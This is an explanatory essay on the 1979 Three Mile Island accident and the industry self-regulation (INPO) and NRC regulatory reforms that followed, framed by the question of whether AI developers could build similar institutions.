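# Nuclear industry self-regulation and regulatory reform after Three Mile Island, and whether AI developers could build the same

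## The accident at Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

On 28 March 1979, part of the second reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station on the Susquehanna River near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. It was the worst accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power. Little radiation escaped, but the accident badly frightened the public and the industry. By January 1980 the electric companies that owned reactors had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that inspects its members' plants. Meanwhile the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors and can shut them down, began to rewrite its rules, and both organizations have overseen the industry since then.

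INPO is a case of self-regulation, in which the companies in an industry set standards for themselves and check one another's compliance. Its inspections are a form of peer review, because the teams include people who run similar plants for other companies and can spot bad habits that no rule mentions. These inspectors also have reasons to be lenient, because the colleague they criticise this year may inspect them next year, and their companies' fees fund INPO. A government regulator can fine a company or close a plant without the company's consent, so it can act when self-regulation fails. The US nuclear industry has both self-regulation and a government regulator. Whether the developers of the most capable AI systems could build the same depends a good deal on why reactor operators did it and what then made them keep to it.

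### The accident

Walker (2004) reconstructs the accident almost minute by minute in *Three Mile Island*, a history that the NRC sponsored without controlling its conclusions. The reactor, TMI-2, was a common type in which water circulates in two separate loops. Water in the primary loop flows through the core and carries away its heat. This water is at about 600 degrees Fahrenheit, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. It heats the water in the secondary loop inside large vessels called steam generators, and the secondary water boils into steam that drives a turbine. Control rods can stop the nuclear reaction almost at once, but the fuel keeps producing heat as its radioactive products decay, so it must stay covered with water long after a shutdown.

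At 4 a.m. some pumps in the secondary loop stopped, for reasons nobody has ever established. A second later the main feedwater pumps, which supply the steam generators, stopped too, and the turbine shut down as designed. Backup pumps started, but someone had left two valves closed between them and the steam generators, so no water got through. The primary loop could no longer shed its heat, and its pressure rose. Within three seconds a relief valve opened to relieve the pressure, and after eight seconds the reactor shut itself down. None of this was unprecedented or especially alarming. But the relief valve, which should have closed ten seconds after it opened, stuck open.

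The operators believed the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out. That light showed only whether electric current was going to the valve to open it, and no instrument showed the valve's position. A gauge on the tank that caught the escaping water would have revealed the leak, but it was behind a seven-foot bank of instruments. More than a hundred alarm lights, both trivial and vital, were flashing on the front of that bank.

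The operators also had no instrument that showed how much water covered the core. They inferred it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the primary loop's pressure with a cushion of steam above the water. The relief valve was on top of this tank. As water poured through the tank and out of the valve, the level in the tank rose while the pressure in the loop fell, and the crew could not make sense of the combination. They had been trained to fear a pressurizer completely full of water, because without the steam cushion they would lose control of the pressure. So when the emergency cooling pumps started automatically after two minutes and pushed in about a thousand gallons a minute, enough to replace what was leaking, the crew saw the added water as a danger. Four and a half minutes into the accident, the shift foreman ordered one pump shut off and the other sharply throttled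 back.

A little over an hour later, the big pumps that drive water through the core began to shake so hard that people felt it in the control room, because steam was forming in the water. The operators turned off two of the pumps at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41, again as their training prescribed, and the water level then sank below the top of the fuel. The metal around the fuel rods reacted with the steam, burst, and gave off hydrogen. At 6:22 a supervisor who had just arrived to relieve the night shift guessed from the readings that the relief valve was at least partly open, so he ordered the block valve behind it closed. The leak had lasted about two hours and twenty minutes and drained some 32,000 gallons, more than a third of the water in the loop. About half of the core melted, although nobody knew that at the time. Walker judges that the crew could have ended the emergency with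 minimal effects at any point in roughly the first hundred minutes by closing the valve, leaving the emergency pumps alone, or keeping the main pumps running.

Some of the radioactivity in the water reached an adjoining building and escaped through a ventilation stack. State surveys detected levels slightly above normal as far away as Harrisburg. Two later inquiries agreed that the release would have a negligible effect on health, or one too small to measure. The alarm was out of proportion to the dose, and both the company and the state contributed to it. On the first morning, Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, was still denying any release beyond the site after a state engineer had told reporters of one. Two days later, the governor announced an advisory evacuation.

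### The warning from Davis-Besse

Much the same thing had happened eighteen months earlier. On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock and Wilcox, lost part of its feedwater supply. A relief valve opened and stuck. The operators misread the signs and turned off the emergency cooling pumps. After twenty-two minutes one of them realized that the valve was open and closed the block valve behind it. The reactor had been running at only 9 percent of full power, and it was not damaged.

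Several people recognised the danger. Safety engineers at Babcock and Wilcox drafted a memorandum warning all owners of the company's reactors against shutting off emergency cooling in such a situation. They thought the same decision would quite possibly have uncovered a core under other conditions. The memorandum stalled among the company's divisions and never went out. In the same year Carlyle Michelson, an engineer with the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, wrote an analysis of how the level in the pressurizer could mislead operators about the water in the core. Babcock and Wilcox and the NRC both received drafts, but neither pursued the matter. Toledo Edison, which owned Davis-Besse, investigated its own incident without recognising its significance.

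The NRC looked into the incident through its Chicago office and two others, and concluded that it held no lesson for other plants. James Creswell, a regional inspector, disagreed and took his concerns to more senior officials. In early March 1979 he met two of the NRC's commissioners and recommended that the agency shut Davis-Besse down, because he thought the incident was part of a pattern of poor management there. On 29 March, the day after the accident in Pennsylvania, one of the commissioners, John Ahearne, asked the staff for a report on Creswell's concerns.

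The manufacturer, the regulator and at least one other utility each knew part of what the crew at Three Mile Island did not. The manufacturer's memorandum was the closest thing to a way of passing information from one plant's control room to another's, but it depended on a company that had reasons not to publicize problems with its product. The NRC put most of its effort into licensing new plants and relatively little into collecting lessons from those already running.

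### What the inquiries found

The NRC's inspectors reported first, in July 1979, and attributed the accident largely to operator error. They cited Metropolitan Edison for 148 violations, for which the agency fined the company a record $155,000. Without the legal cap, the fine would have been $725,000.

The operators at Three Mile Island were good by the standards of the day, which makes it hard to blame the accident on them. The two men in the control room, their foreman and their shift supervisor had all come out of the navy's nuclear programme, and the plant's operators scored above the national average in the NRC's licensing examinations. Their worst decisions followed their training, which concentrated on routine tasks and minor faults and gave them little practice in diagnosing a problem when the instruments seemed to contradict one another.

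President Carter's commission of inquiry, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, took this broader view when it reported at the end of October 1979. It called the basic problems "people-related" and thought the equipment good enough that, without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident. But the people it meant included managers as well as control room staff. It found that managers at Metropolitan Edison, its parent company and Babcock and Wilcox had failed to gather, analyse or act on safety information, and that everyone had focused on the soundness of the equipment and neglected the people who ran it. The commission believed that a warning to other owners after Davis-Besse could have prevented the accident.

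The Kemeny commission was equally critical of the NRC, which it believed could not provide an acceptable level of safety as then organised and staffed. The reasons were partly historical. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) recounts that when Congress opened reactors to private companies in 1954, it told a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both to promote the new industry and to protect the public from it. The NRC took over the job of protecting the public in 1975. The Kemeny commission thought that the NRC had kept some of the old promotional attitude and relied too heavily on what companies chose to report about themselves.

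The NRC's own special inquiry reached much the same conclusions as Kemeny's. Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, led a staff of more than fifty NRC professionals and twenty-five outsiders, and delivered his summary in January 1980 after some 270 formal depositions. He found that the main deficiencies in reactor safety were management problems and that the NRC had "virtually ignored" operator training and the competence of the companies it licensed. He described the agency as not so much badly managed as not managed at all. The agreement with Kemeny is some evidence for these findings, because the NRC paid for Rogovin's inquiry and supplied most of its staff. Rogovin was less convincing on whether the company had deliberately hidden the gravity of the accident on the first day. He found no direct evidence that it had, but two of the five NRC commissioners remained unpersuaded.

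Both inquiries recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the commission but replaced its chairman, and the agency set to work on its rules and inspections. Kemeny's panel, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, wanted the regulator to prescribe strict standards. But it reasoned that a company can meet every government requirement and still be unsafe, so it said the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence".

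NRC inspectors concentrated on equipment that counted as "safety-related". The relief valve did not count because the block valve behind it could do its job, and the block valve did not count because the relief valve was in front of it. A utility could therefore satisfy the inspectors completely without anyone having looked hard at either valve.

### The industry in 1979

The companies that received this advice ran sixty-five reactors in early 1979, and thirty-eight more were due for completion by the end of 1982. Four manufacturers had supplied the reactors. Sixty companies named a coordinator to work with the industry's technical study of the accident, which suggests roughly how many utilities ran reactors or had a stake in them. Most were private firms that sold electricity in their own territories, without competitors, at prices set by a state commission. A utility that told the others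 how it had nearly wrecked a reactor therefore lost no customers to them.

It also had no particular reason to make the call. Each company dealt with its own manufacturer, its own state commission and the NRC, and could run its reactors for years without learning much about how the others ran theirs. As part of the response to the accident, owners of the same make of reactor formed groups to deal jointly with their manufacturer.

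After the accident, executives concluded that a serious accident at one plant could damage or even destroy the whole industry, including companies with excellent records, because the public did not distinguish between well-run and badly run utilities. Rees's book on nuclear safety after the accident, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from this predicament. He calls the system the companies went on to build "communitarian regulation", meaning that the pressure on a member comes largely from the other members.

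### The founding of INPO

Within two weeks of the accident, the chief executives had a committee of eight senior utility executives, chaired by Floyd Lewis of Middle South Utilities, to coordinate their response. *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*, a talk Selby gave that autumn as head of the Michigan utility Consumers Power, describes the committee's work from the industry's side. The committee first had the industry's research institute set up a Nuclear Safety Analysis Center to establish what had gone wrong technically. The center published its first report in July, using instrument charts and computer records rather than anyone's memory. It counted roughly two dozen contributing factors, and a small difference in almost any one of them would have prevented the damage. Selby concluded that regulators should choose a few important remedies, since many hasty ones would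 interfere with each other. He may well be right, though one would expect the head of a utility to reach that conclusion.

A policy committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, proposed the second body, INPO. Its members thought the accident had exposed a lasting weakness in how companies chose, trained and assessed their operators. The chief executives' committee then appointed a steering group under W. S. Lee of Duke Power and A. J. Pfister of the Salt River Project, an Arizona utility. All this was under way when the Kemeny commission reported, so the commission's call for the industry to police itself gave public backing to a plan the companies already had.

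According to Selby, INPO was to set industry-wide benchmarks for excellence in running a plant, evaluate plants independently against them, set education and training requirements for operating staff, and accredit the organisations that trained them. Plant staff would help draw up the benchmarks, and INPO would help utilities help themselves without taking over their managers' responsibilities. Membership would be voluntary, but Selby expected that companies would have to join to get the better plant insurance the industry was also planning.

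INPO opened in January 1980, nine months after the accident, with plans for a staff of two hundred and an annual budget of $11 million. The utilities paid all of it, about $170,000 for each reactor then running, which was small compared with the cost of owning one.

Besides fearing another accident, the executives could see that the NRC was taking a new interest in how they managed their companies, and Walker finds that they wanted to limit the role it might assume. Selby said openly that regulation mattered less to real safety than the utilities' own efforts, just as the Kemeny report was criticising both. Sceptics of self-regulation can find plenty of support for their view here. But the wish to keep the NRC at a distance was also a reason to make INPO work, because an institute that existed only for show would have done little to hold off a regulator under that much pressure to act.

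INPO chose Eugene Wilkinson as its first president. He was a retired vice admiral who had been the first captain of the *Nautilus*, the navy's first nuclear submarine. His successor, Zack Pate, had also served in nuclear submarines. One reason for choosing navy men was that the navy had been running reactors since the mid-1950s and was already the main source of operators for commercial plants. But the crew at Three Mile Island had also come from the navy, and their experience had not prevented the accident, so individual experience can hardly have been the only reason. The navy ran its reactors as one programme under Admiral Hyman Rickover, with common training and examiners from outside each ship. The utilities had sixty-five reactors but no equivalent programme.

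When INPO's teams began visiting plants, they ranked weak control by management among the main problems they found. Often the company's top executives had not known that their plant had a safety problem.

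## What the NRC changed in its rules and inspections

Within days of the accident, the NRC began sending bulletins to operating plants. It sent nine between 1 April and 26 July 1979, varying them by reactor design, and reviewed each company's response. A staff task force then listed urgent lessons, which the NRC turned into requirements by letter. The NRC also warned owners to expect more requirements once it had read the Kemeny and Rogovin reports.

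The staff next combined the recommendations in a single TMI Action Plan, NUREG-0660 (the prefix marks an NRC technical report). The plan was not binding, but the commissioners approved particular items from it. In November 1980 the NRC sent these items to every company that held or wanted an operating licence, in *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (NUREG-0737). This was a long letter from the head of licensing, with a schedule and an explanation for each item. Owners of operating reactors had 45 days to confirm that they would meet the dates.

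A letter isn't a regulation, so the NRC also prepared orders to make the requirements binding. An order changes the terms of a plant's licence, which makes ignoring it a violation. The agency had even more leverage over plants that were not yet running. It had stopped granting operating licences after the accident, so a utility with a finished reactor and no licence had a strong reason to meet the requirements. Walker and Wellock date the first new full-power licence to August 1980, and more than forty reactors received one over the next nine years.

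### Control rooms and operators

The most direct fixes were to the instruments that had misled the crew. NUREG-0737 required a signal of the relief valve's actual position and instruments to warn operators when the core was losing its cooling. Companies had to review their control rooms for layouts that made mistakes more likely, and install a console that put the most important readings in one place. The NRC's *Task I.D* describes the aim as giving operators better information to help them prevent accidents or cope with them.

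The NRC also required new emergency procedures for small leaks and for a core that was losing its cooling. To use the older procedures, the crew had to know which kind of accident they were dealing with. With the new ones, operators started from symptoms, such as falling pressure, and had steps for keeping the core covered before they knew the cause.

Before the accident, the NRC required little of operators. According to *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, a licence required a high-school education, two years of work in a power plant, only one of which had to be at a nuclear plant, and a score of 70 percent in the examination. Applicants who barely passed got no extra training. The NRC later raised the pass mark to 80 percent overall, and in 1987 it required companies to test operators on simulators that behaved like their own control rooms. The simulators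 probably mattered more than the pass mark, because the crew at Three Mile Island had done well in examinations but lacked practice.

The NRC's *Section 1. TMI Action Plan Items* lists the shift technical advisor first. The advisor, who had an engineering or science education, joined every shift to advise the supervisor but did not operate the controls. The reasoning was that someone who isn't busy responding to alarms is more likely to notice that the crew has misunderstood the problem. The accident supports this, since the person who finally guessed that the valve was open had only just arrived. From 1985 the NRC let companies give the job to a suitably educated senior operator. This saved a salary and provided an advisor who knew the plant well, but it gave up some of the detachment the job was meant to provide.

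### Inspectors and operating events

In the 1970s, the NRC's predecessor began a two-site trial of resident inspectors, who work full time at one plant. Until then, inspectors had come from regional offices, and their visits were infrequent and rather superficial. The NRC extended the scheme in 1977, and after the accident it decided to station at least two inspectors at each site. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* reports that the NRC hired 146 inspectors.

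According to Walker and Wellock, inspection hours had doubled by the early 1980s. But the number of inspection procedures more than doubled, so the resident inspectors struggled to finish their work on schedule. In 1987 the NRC staff told inspectors to spend more time watching the plant at work and less time reviewing documents. Eight years later the NRC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found that the residents still had no clear idea how to do this.

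Even a resident inspector sees only a small part of what happens at a plant. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that companies were the first to identify all sixteen significant events that the NRC reported for 1993. The people who run a plant should notice trouble before an inspector does, but this means that the NRC depends on companies to report honestly, and they have not always done so. In 1990, the Vogtle plant in Georgia lost its outside power, and its one available emergency generator failed for thirty-six minutes. A senior manager afterward gave the NRC misleading results from tests of the generators.

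The agency also set up an office to analyse reports from operating plants, in response to the neglected warning from Davis-Besse. The office's first director was Carlyle Michelson, the engineer whose analysis of the pressurizer the NRC had failed to pursue before the accident.

### Emergency planning

The confused evacuation around Three Mile Island led to a rule that every nuclear utility must have a plan for evacuating the population within ten miles of its plant. Utilities had to draw up these plans with state and local police, fire and civil defence authorities. The NRC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency would then test the plans.

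The NRC could not make a state take part in emergency planning, which gave opponents of a new plant something close to a veto. New York refused to join in planning for Shoreham, a finished plant on Long Island, arguing that nobody could evacuate the island. The owner eventually agreed not to operate the plant in return for concessions from the state. Massachusetts also refused to take part in planning for Seabrook, just across the border in New Hampshire. In 1988 the NRC adopted a "realism rule", which assumed that state and local officials would do their best to protect people in a real emergency, even if they had refused to plan for one. This allowed the NRC to judge a plan that the utility had written alone, and it licensed Seabrook on that basis.

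The assumption is plausible about officials' motives. But police and bus drivers also need to have practised the plan, and a state that refuses to plan is unlikely to hold drills.

### Risk assessment, safety goals and the backfit rule

These measures all responded to an accident that had already happened. To anticipate other accidents, the NRC gradually adopted probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often each chain of failures would damage a reactor's core. For example, if a plant loses its feedwater once every ten years, the backup pumps then fail one time in a thousand, and the operators then fail to cool the core another way one time in ten, multiplying these rates gives one damaged core every 100,000 years from this chain. Analysts do the same for thousands of other chains and add up the results.

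A large study led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already used this method. Published in 1975, it concluded that the risks of nuclear power were very small. After criticism of the study's summary, the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary in January 1979, two months before the accident. The older approach was to imagine credible accidents and require several layers of protection against each. This had worked quite well at Three Mile Island, where the containment building held, but it gave little guidance on which hazards deserved the most attention or when another layer was worth its price.

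In 1986 the commissioners adopted safety goals that defined how much risk was acceptable. A plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to a neighbour's risk of sudden death from accidents or to their risk of dying from cancer. The goals are policy rather than regulations, so a company can't violate them. For everyday purposes the NRC came to use a simpler benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation, or about one a century for a hundred reactors.

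Risk estimates of this kind are uncertain. According to one NRC tabulation, the true frequency of core melting could be ten times higher or lower than the estimate. The commissioners encouraged wide use of risk assessment in 1995, but in 1997 they required a containment spray system in a new Westinghouse design even though calculations indicated that the design was safe enough without one.

Risk calculations mattered most when the NRC wanted to require changes at a plant it had already licensed. Companies complained about the many demands that followed the accident, and in 1985 the commissioners adopted the backfit rule. Under the rule, the staff must normally show that a new requirement for an existing plant would substantially increase safety and that the gain justifies the cost. After a court struck down the first version, the NRC reissued the rule in 1988 and made clear that the staff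 may not consider cost when a change is necessary for adequate protection of the public.

One commissioner, James Asselstine, dissented in 1985. He could think of no other agency "so eager to stymie its own ability to carry out its responsibilities". He pointed out that the commission itself estimated the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about fifty-fifty. For a hundred reactors, that is roughly one accident per 3,000 years of reactor operation, about three times as often as the benchmark allows. If the commission believed its own estimate, it had reason not to make safety improvements harder to require. The case for the rule is that unnecessary demands also do harm, by distracting managers and operators from more important problems. But the rule puts the burden of proof on the regulator, and that burden is hard to meet for rare accidents.

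### Safety issues that stayed open

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, made the fiercest criticism of this record in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996). The title comes from the testimony of an NRC official who thought his agency had given in to the industry. POGO's main charge was that serious problems affecting many reactors could go unresolved for nearly twenty years. It counted 76 high-priority improvements that companies had not made, at no fewer than 62 of the 110 operating reactors, and 389 more that companies claimed to have made but the NRC had not verified. The improvements came from the agency's general lists of safety issues, which were separate from the TMI Action Plan.

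Much of the argument was about what "resolved" meant. The NRC (1996) counted only eighteen unresolved generic safety issues, but it considered an issue resolved once it had decided what to do, even if no plant had made the change or the NRC had decided to do nothing. Of 62 high-priority issues since 1984, it had closed 33 without any new requirement. Some of these may have turned out to be harmless on closer study, so the count alone doesn't prove neglect.

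The NRC's handling of emergency sumps is harder to excuse. After a large leak, a plant must collect the spilled water at the bottom of the containment building and pump it back through the core. Debris can clog the strainers that filter this water and cut off the supply. In 1985 the NRC resolved the issue with a requirement that applied only to companies seeking new construction permits, and nobody had applied for one since 1978. Strainers then clogged at a Swedish plant in 1992, twice at Perry in Ohio in 1993 and at Limerick in Pennsylvania in 1995, and the agency had to reopen the issue.

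POGO also quotes an NRC spokesperson who said in 1984 that the agency had created the generic list to accommodate the industry, so that it could license plants before settling significant safety questions. Companies would make the changes later "without regard to cost". In 1985 the NRC adopted the backfit rule, which made cost a consideration for most such changes.

The NRC replied largely that its records were out of date. *Management of Safety Issues* (Collins, 1998), a letter to POGO from the director of the NRC's reactor office, listed fifteen items from the TMI Action Plan that companies had not carried out and ten that inspectors had not verified. All but one were open only at Browns Ferry 1, an Alabama reactor that had been shut since the mid-1980s. The exception, which concerned keeping control rooms habitable in an accident, was also open at three other reactors. POGO had asked for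 deadlines with penalties. Collins replied that because plants differed, the agency generally asked each company to propose its own schedule, and that it could penalise companies that broke its requirements.

A 1997 dispute over a plant in Washington state shows how bad the NRC's records were. POGO announced that the plant lacked an emergency generator, but it had three. POGO had relied on an NRC list that still showed the item as open, and an NRC spokesman admitted that clearing the database had been on the to-do list for a decade or longer. POGO had been careless, but one could reasonably reply that a regulator with such records can't tell which plants have which defects.

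Better bookkeeping could not explain everything, because Collins's own figures showed that 58 plants had not finished work on their equipment's ability to survive an earthquake. This issue probably made up most of POGO's 76. The criticism is therefore stronger for the general safety issues than for the lessons of Three Mile Island, because by 1998 companies had carried out the Action Plan's requirements at nearly every operating plant.

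### The Reactor Oversight Process

Critics also attacked the way the NRC judged whole plants. It gave each plant numerical scores, which companies found arbitrary, and twice a year its senior managers met to decide which plants to put on a "watch list". In January 1996 the list had eleven reactors, including three that the NRC had marked only as declining. The two at Dresden in Illinois had been on it for most of a decade, so being listed evidently did not force quick improvement.

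Both reactors at the South Texas plant were shut from early 1993 into 1994 after a series of equipment failures. The NRC later found that many of the problems had been evident in its own inspection reports, but nobody had used those reports properly when assessing the plant as a whole. In 1996 the commissioners discussed the senior managers' meeting, and the NRC had the consultants Arthur Andersen study how the meeting worked.

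The NRC also faced political pressure. The Nation reports that Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut its budget in the 1990s unless it went easier on the industry, and that the agency's fines then fell sharply. The magazine is openly critical of nuclear power, but the timing is some reason to be suspicious of what the NRC did next.

In 2000 the NRC replaced the scores and the watch list with the Reactor Oversight Process, which divides safety into seven "cornerstones": the events that can start an accident, the systems that limit one, the barriers that hold in radioactivity, emergency preparedness, radiation safety for the public, radiation safety for workers, and security. For each cornerstone, companies report performance indicators every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and NRC inspectors carry out a basic set of inspections at every plant.

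The NRC gives each indicator and inspection finding a colour. Green means very little safety significance, and white, yellow and red mean progressively more. For many reactor problems, the colour depends on how much the problem raised the yearly chance of core damage. White starts at an increase of one in a million, yellow at one in 100,000 and red at one in 10,000.

The colours then place the plant in one of five columns in an "action matrix". A plant with only green results stays in the first column and gets the basic inspections. One or two white results usually move it to the second, where inspectors check whether the company has found and corrected the cause. A yellow result, or several white ones in the same area, moves it to the third and leads to a broader inspection. A red result or repeated serious problems move it to the fourth, where a large team examines how the company runs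 the plant. In the fifth, the NRC doesn't allow the plant to operate. The usual penalty is more inspection, which the company pays for, and the NRC publishes the results.

One of the failures at South Texas predates this system but can illustrate it. A pump that supplies the steam generators in an emergency had been out of order for 40 days, when the plant's limit was three. The NRC fined the company $325,000 for this and other equipment that was not working. Under the newer process, inspectors would first ask whether the company should have prevented the problem and whether it was more than minor. An analyst would then estimate the added risk. If a year without the pump raised the chance of core damage by one in 20,000, then 40 days would raise it by about one in 180,000, which would be rated white. The company could contest the rating before the NRC made it final. The plant would then move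 to the second column, and inspectors would return to check the company's account of the cause and its repairs.

At South Texas, however, two of the three emergency diesel generators had also been out of order. The pump ran on steam, so it mattered most when the plant had lost electrical power, which was more likely without those generators. A risk calculation can account for such combinations better than a general maintenance score can, and it might well have produced a worse colour.

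But the calculation can only start once somebody has found the problem. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than half an inch of metal at one spot. The NRC had been giving the plant green findings, which meant only that inspectors knew of nothing serious, not that the plant had no serious problems. A speaker at a later hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives called those findings "entirely wrong" but also credited the agency with improving the process since.

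### What remained at the start of 2025

Most of the reforms were still in force almost forty-six years after the accident.

| Reform | Form | Status at the start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Valve-position signals, core-cooling instruments and safety displays | Hardware | In force |
| Ten-mile emergency plans | Rule | In force for existing plants |
| Operator examinations and simulators | Rule | In force |
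| Backfit rule | Rule | In force, as reissued in 1988 |
| Shift technical advisor | Staffing | In force, often as part of a senior operator's job |
| Resident inspectors | Staffing | In force |
| Separate office for operating events | Staffing | Closed in 1999; other NRC offices took over its work |
| Safety goals and risk assessment | Practice | In use |
| Plant scores and watch list | Practice | Replaced by the Reactor Oversight Process |
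| Reactor Oversight Process | Practice | In use, before the inspection cuts of 2026 |

Some parts of the Action Plan lapsed. One item on licensing hearings had a solution available by 1986 but no decision, and in 2011 the NRC staff said their programme would not pursue such items further.

The NRC must propose a change in public and answer comments before it can abolish a regulation, and a company has little reason to remove an instrument it has already paid for. The agency can much more easily change how many hours its inspectors spend at a plant.

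## How INPO evaluates plants, accredits training and spreads lessons

INPO sends experienced people to look at a plant, tell the chief executive what they saw, and come back later to see what has changed. It also reviews how plants train their staff and shares the lessons of one plant's mistakes with all the others. It cannot fine a company or take away its licence.

INPO keeps its reports on individual plants confidential, so most public information about this work comes from INPO itself. The two fullest accounts are INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) and the part INPO wrote for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. They are good evidence of INPO's procedures, but much weaker evidence of how strictly INPO applies them.

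### Staff, money and borrowed experts

Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). INPO's annual budget is about $110 million, ten times what its founders planned for 1980, not adjusted for inflation. Most of it comes from members' dues, which depend on how many sites and reactors each company has. A board of utility executives approves the dues. In 2007 the board had twelve chief executives and two company presidents, and a separate council of nine to fifteen people, mostly from outside the industry, advised it.

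INPO has about 305 permanent employees at its headquarters in Atlanta, and staff on loan bring the total to about 375. Loaned employees usually return to their companies after eighteen to twenty-four months. They and a few liaison engineers from abroad make up about a third of the technical staff.

INPO also borrows people for single visits, including peer evaluators, who work for one operator and help evaluate another operator's plant. It expected the industry to supply about 650 people for short assignments in 2025, roughly twice INPO's permanent staff. They take home ideas from the plants they visit. They also know how plants run today, whereas a full-time inspector's knowledge may gradually become outdated.

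INPO has its own managers lead the evaluation teams to keep peers from going easy on each other. Those managers and their superiors originally decided each plant's overall rating. An engineer visiting from another plant can still soften an observation, but can't promise a good rating in exchange for one at their own plant later.

### The plant evaluation

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. For most of its history, it sent a large team that looked at nearly everything. In 2007 a team had fifteen to twenty people, including licensed senior operators, other peers from several companies, a peer from the host company and an industry executive as an adviser. About every six years, a review by the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which the industry founded after the Chernobyl accident, replaced INPO's. The two reviews had much in common because INPO runs WANO's Atlanta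 centre.

Before the visit, the team studies the plant's data and sometimes watches work during a refuelling shutdown, when the site is busiest. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, the team then spends two weeks on site. Its members divide up the plant's main areas of work, such as operations, maintenance, engineering, chemistry, radiation protection and training. They also look at matters that no single department controls, such as whether managers set high standards and whether staff take small problems seriously.

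Much of a plant evaluation consists of watching people work. Evaluators observe control room crews and their instructors during simulated emergencies. If the plant is starting up, shutting down or refuelling, they watch that too. According to an INPO job advertisement on Climate Change Jobs, a lead evaluator directs observations and interviews, reviews documents, analyses the results and briefs the plant's managers.

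The evaluators compare what they see with INPO's "performance objectives and criteria". Each objective broadly describes good performance in an area, and the criteria under it are more specific. INPO writes them with advice from its members but makes no exceptions for a particular company's circumstances, such as an agreement with a union. Evaluators can rarely conclude much about a plant from one lapse. When several observations together show a large enough gap between the plant and an objective, the team writes an "area for improvement", which records the gap and its causes. The team also records strengths that other plants could copy.

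The evaluation ends with an exit meeting where the team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive, who can then hardly claim not to know about the plant's problems. The team may also pass on impressions it can't fully document. INPO calls these comments subjective and often intuitive, and offers them so that the company can deal with a weakness before it affects the plant's results.

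The chief executive also learns the plant's rating, from 1 to 5. The practice goes back to a workshop for chief executives in 1983, where INPO gave each of them a set of indicators that included its overall view of their plant. The board then approved giving such an assessment privately after every evaluation, and INPO later turned it into a number. INPO has published only part of what the numbers mean:

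| Rating | Meaning, as INPO described it in 2007 |
|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent. Strong leaders, self-critical staff, exceptionally reliable equipment |
| 2 | Shares the strengths that INPO lists for plants rated 1 |
| 3 and 4 | May have low standards among leaders, weak daily operations, widespread equipment problems or gaps in basic knowledge |
| 5 | The margin to nuclear safety is substantially reduced |

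By 2007, INPO had not given a 5 for more than ten years. It noted that the number of plants rated 1 or 2 had stayed fairly constant while its standards rose. A 2 from 2005 therefore probably reflected better performance than a 2 from 1990, so the ratings are a poor measure of progress, even for someone allowed to see them.

The company must respond in writing to each area for improvement and commit to specific repairs or changes, which INPO includes in the final report. Later teams check whether those repairs and changes worked. In the meantime, the plant can ask for help. INPO made 289 assistance visits in 2006 and brought along 327 people from other plants, chosen where possible because their plant did the job in question particularly well.

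Plants also help each other directly. In 2006 the River Bend plant in Louisiana had to reduce power and shut down several times because of problems that could have affected its fuel. One of its operators phoned Ed McVey, a reactor engineering manager at the rival company Exelon, whom he had met on an industry committee. With his managers' full support, McVey spent a week with River Bend's operations department, and Reliabilityweb reports that the plant successfully adopted his suggestions over the next year.

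A low rating has consequences beyond the extra work. Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists industry pressure and insurance rates among the things that hold members to account.

### Smaller visits since 2021

In 2021 INPO stopped treating every plant much the same. WANO reviews still involve eighteen to twenty-five people, but halfway between them INPO now makes what it calls a continuum site visit. The basic team has only four members: the INPO employee who follows that plant, a specialist in how organisations work, a senior representative for the exit meeting and one peer from the industry. INPO adds people if the plant's record warrants it. The visit still includes simulated emergencies, a rating from 1 to 5 and a meeting with the chief executive.

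INPO can send fewer people partly because, since 2014, it has systematically watched plants between visits. An employee responsible for about six stations follows their data, talks to their managers and sends each US station a summary twice a quarter. INPO then puts the station in one of three categories. "Monitoring" is for the strongest plants and involves only routine contact. "Augmented monitoring" requires a detailed plan for improvement. "Full monitoring" is for plants that INPO thinks can't recover without help, and the worst of these go into a "special focus" group.

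Jeff Place, the INPO executive in charge of this work, said in an interview that just under 70 percent of stations were in the category with the least contact, and that INPO wanted to raise that to 90 percent by 2030 (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*).

If most plants are doing well, it makes sense to concentrate on the others. Smaller visits also take up less of managers' time. But as in the NRC's Reactor Oversight Process, the data show only problems that somebody has already found. INPO sent people who run plants so that they would notice the rest, and a team of four can watch far fewer shifts than a team of twenty. INPO's target also gives it a slight incentive to classify a plant as strong. The effect of the change depends on whether INPO enlarges its teams early enough, which nobody outside the industry can easily check.

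### Excellence and adequate protection

INPO assesses how far a plant falls short of the best performance the industry knows how to achieve, while the NRC checks whether the plant meets its licence and the regulations, which are supposed to ensure adequate protection of the public.

INPO's standard for leaking fuel, for example, was stricter than the NRC's. Reactor fuel is sealed inside metal tubes, and a few of these develop small leaks. In 2007 the leaks in US reactors were well within the NRC's limits, but the industry had set itself a goal of no leaks, and INPO treated each one as a failure to meet its standard. It worked with utilities and fuel suppliers on the causes, such as loose debris and corrosion.

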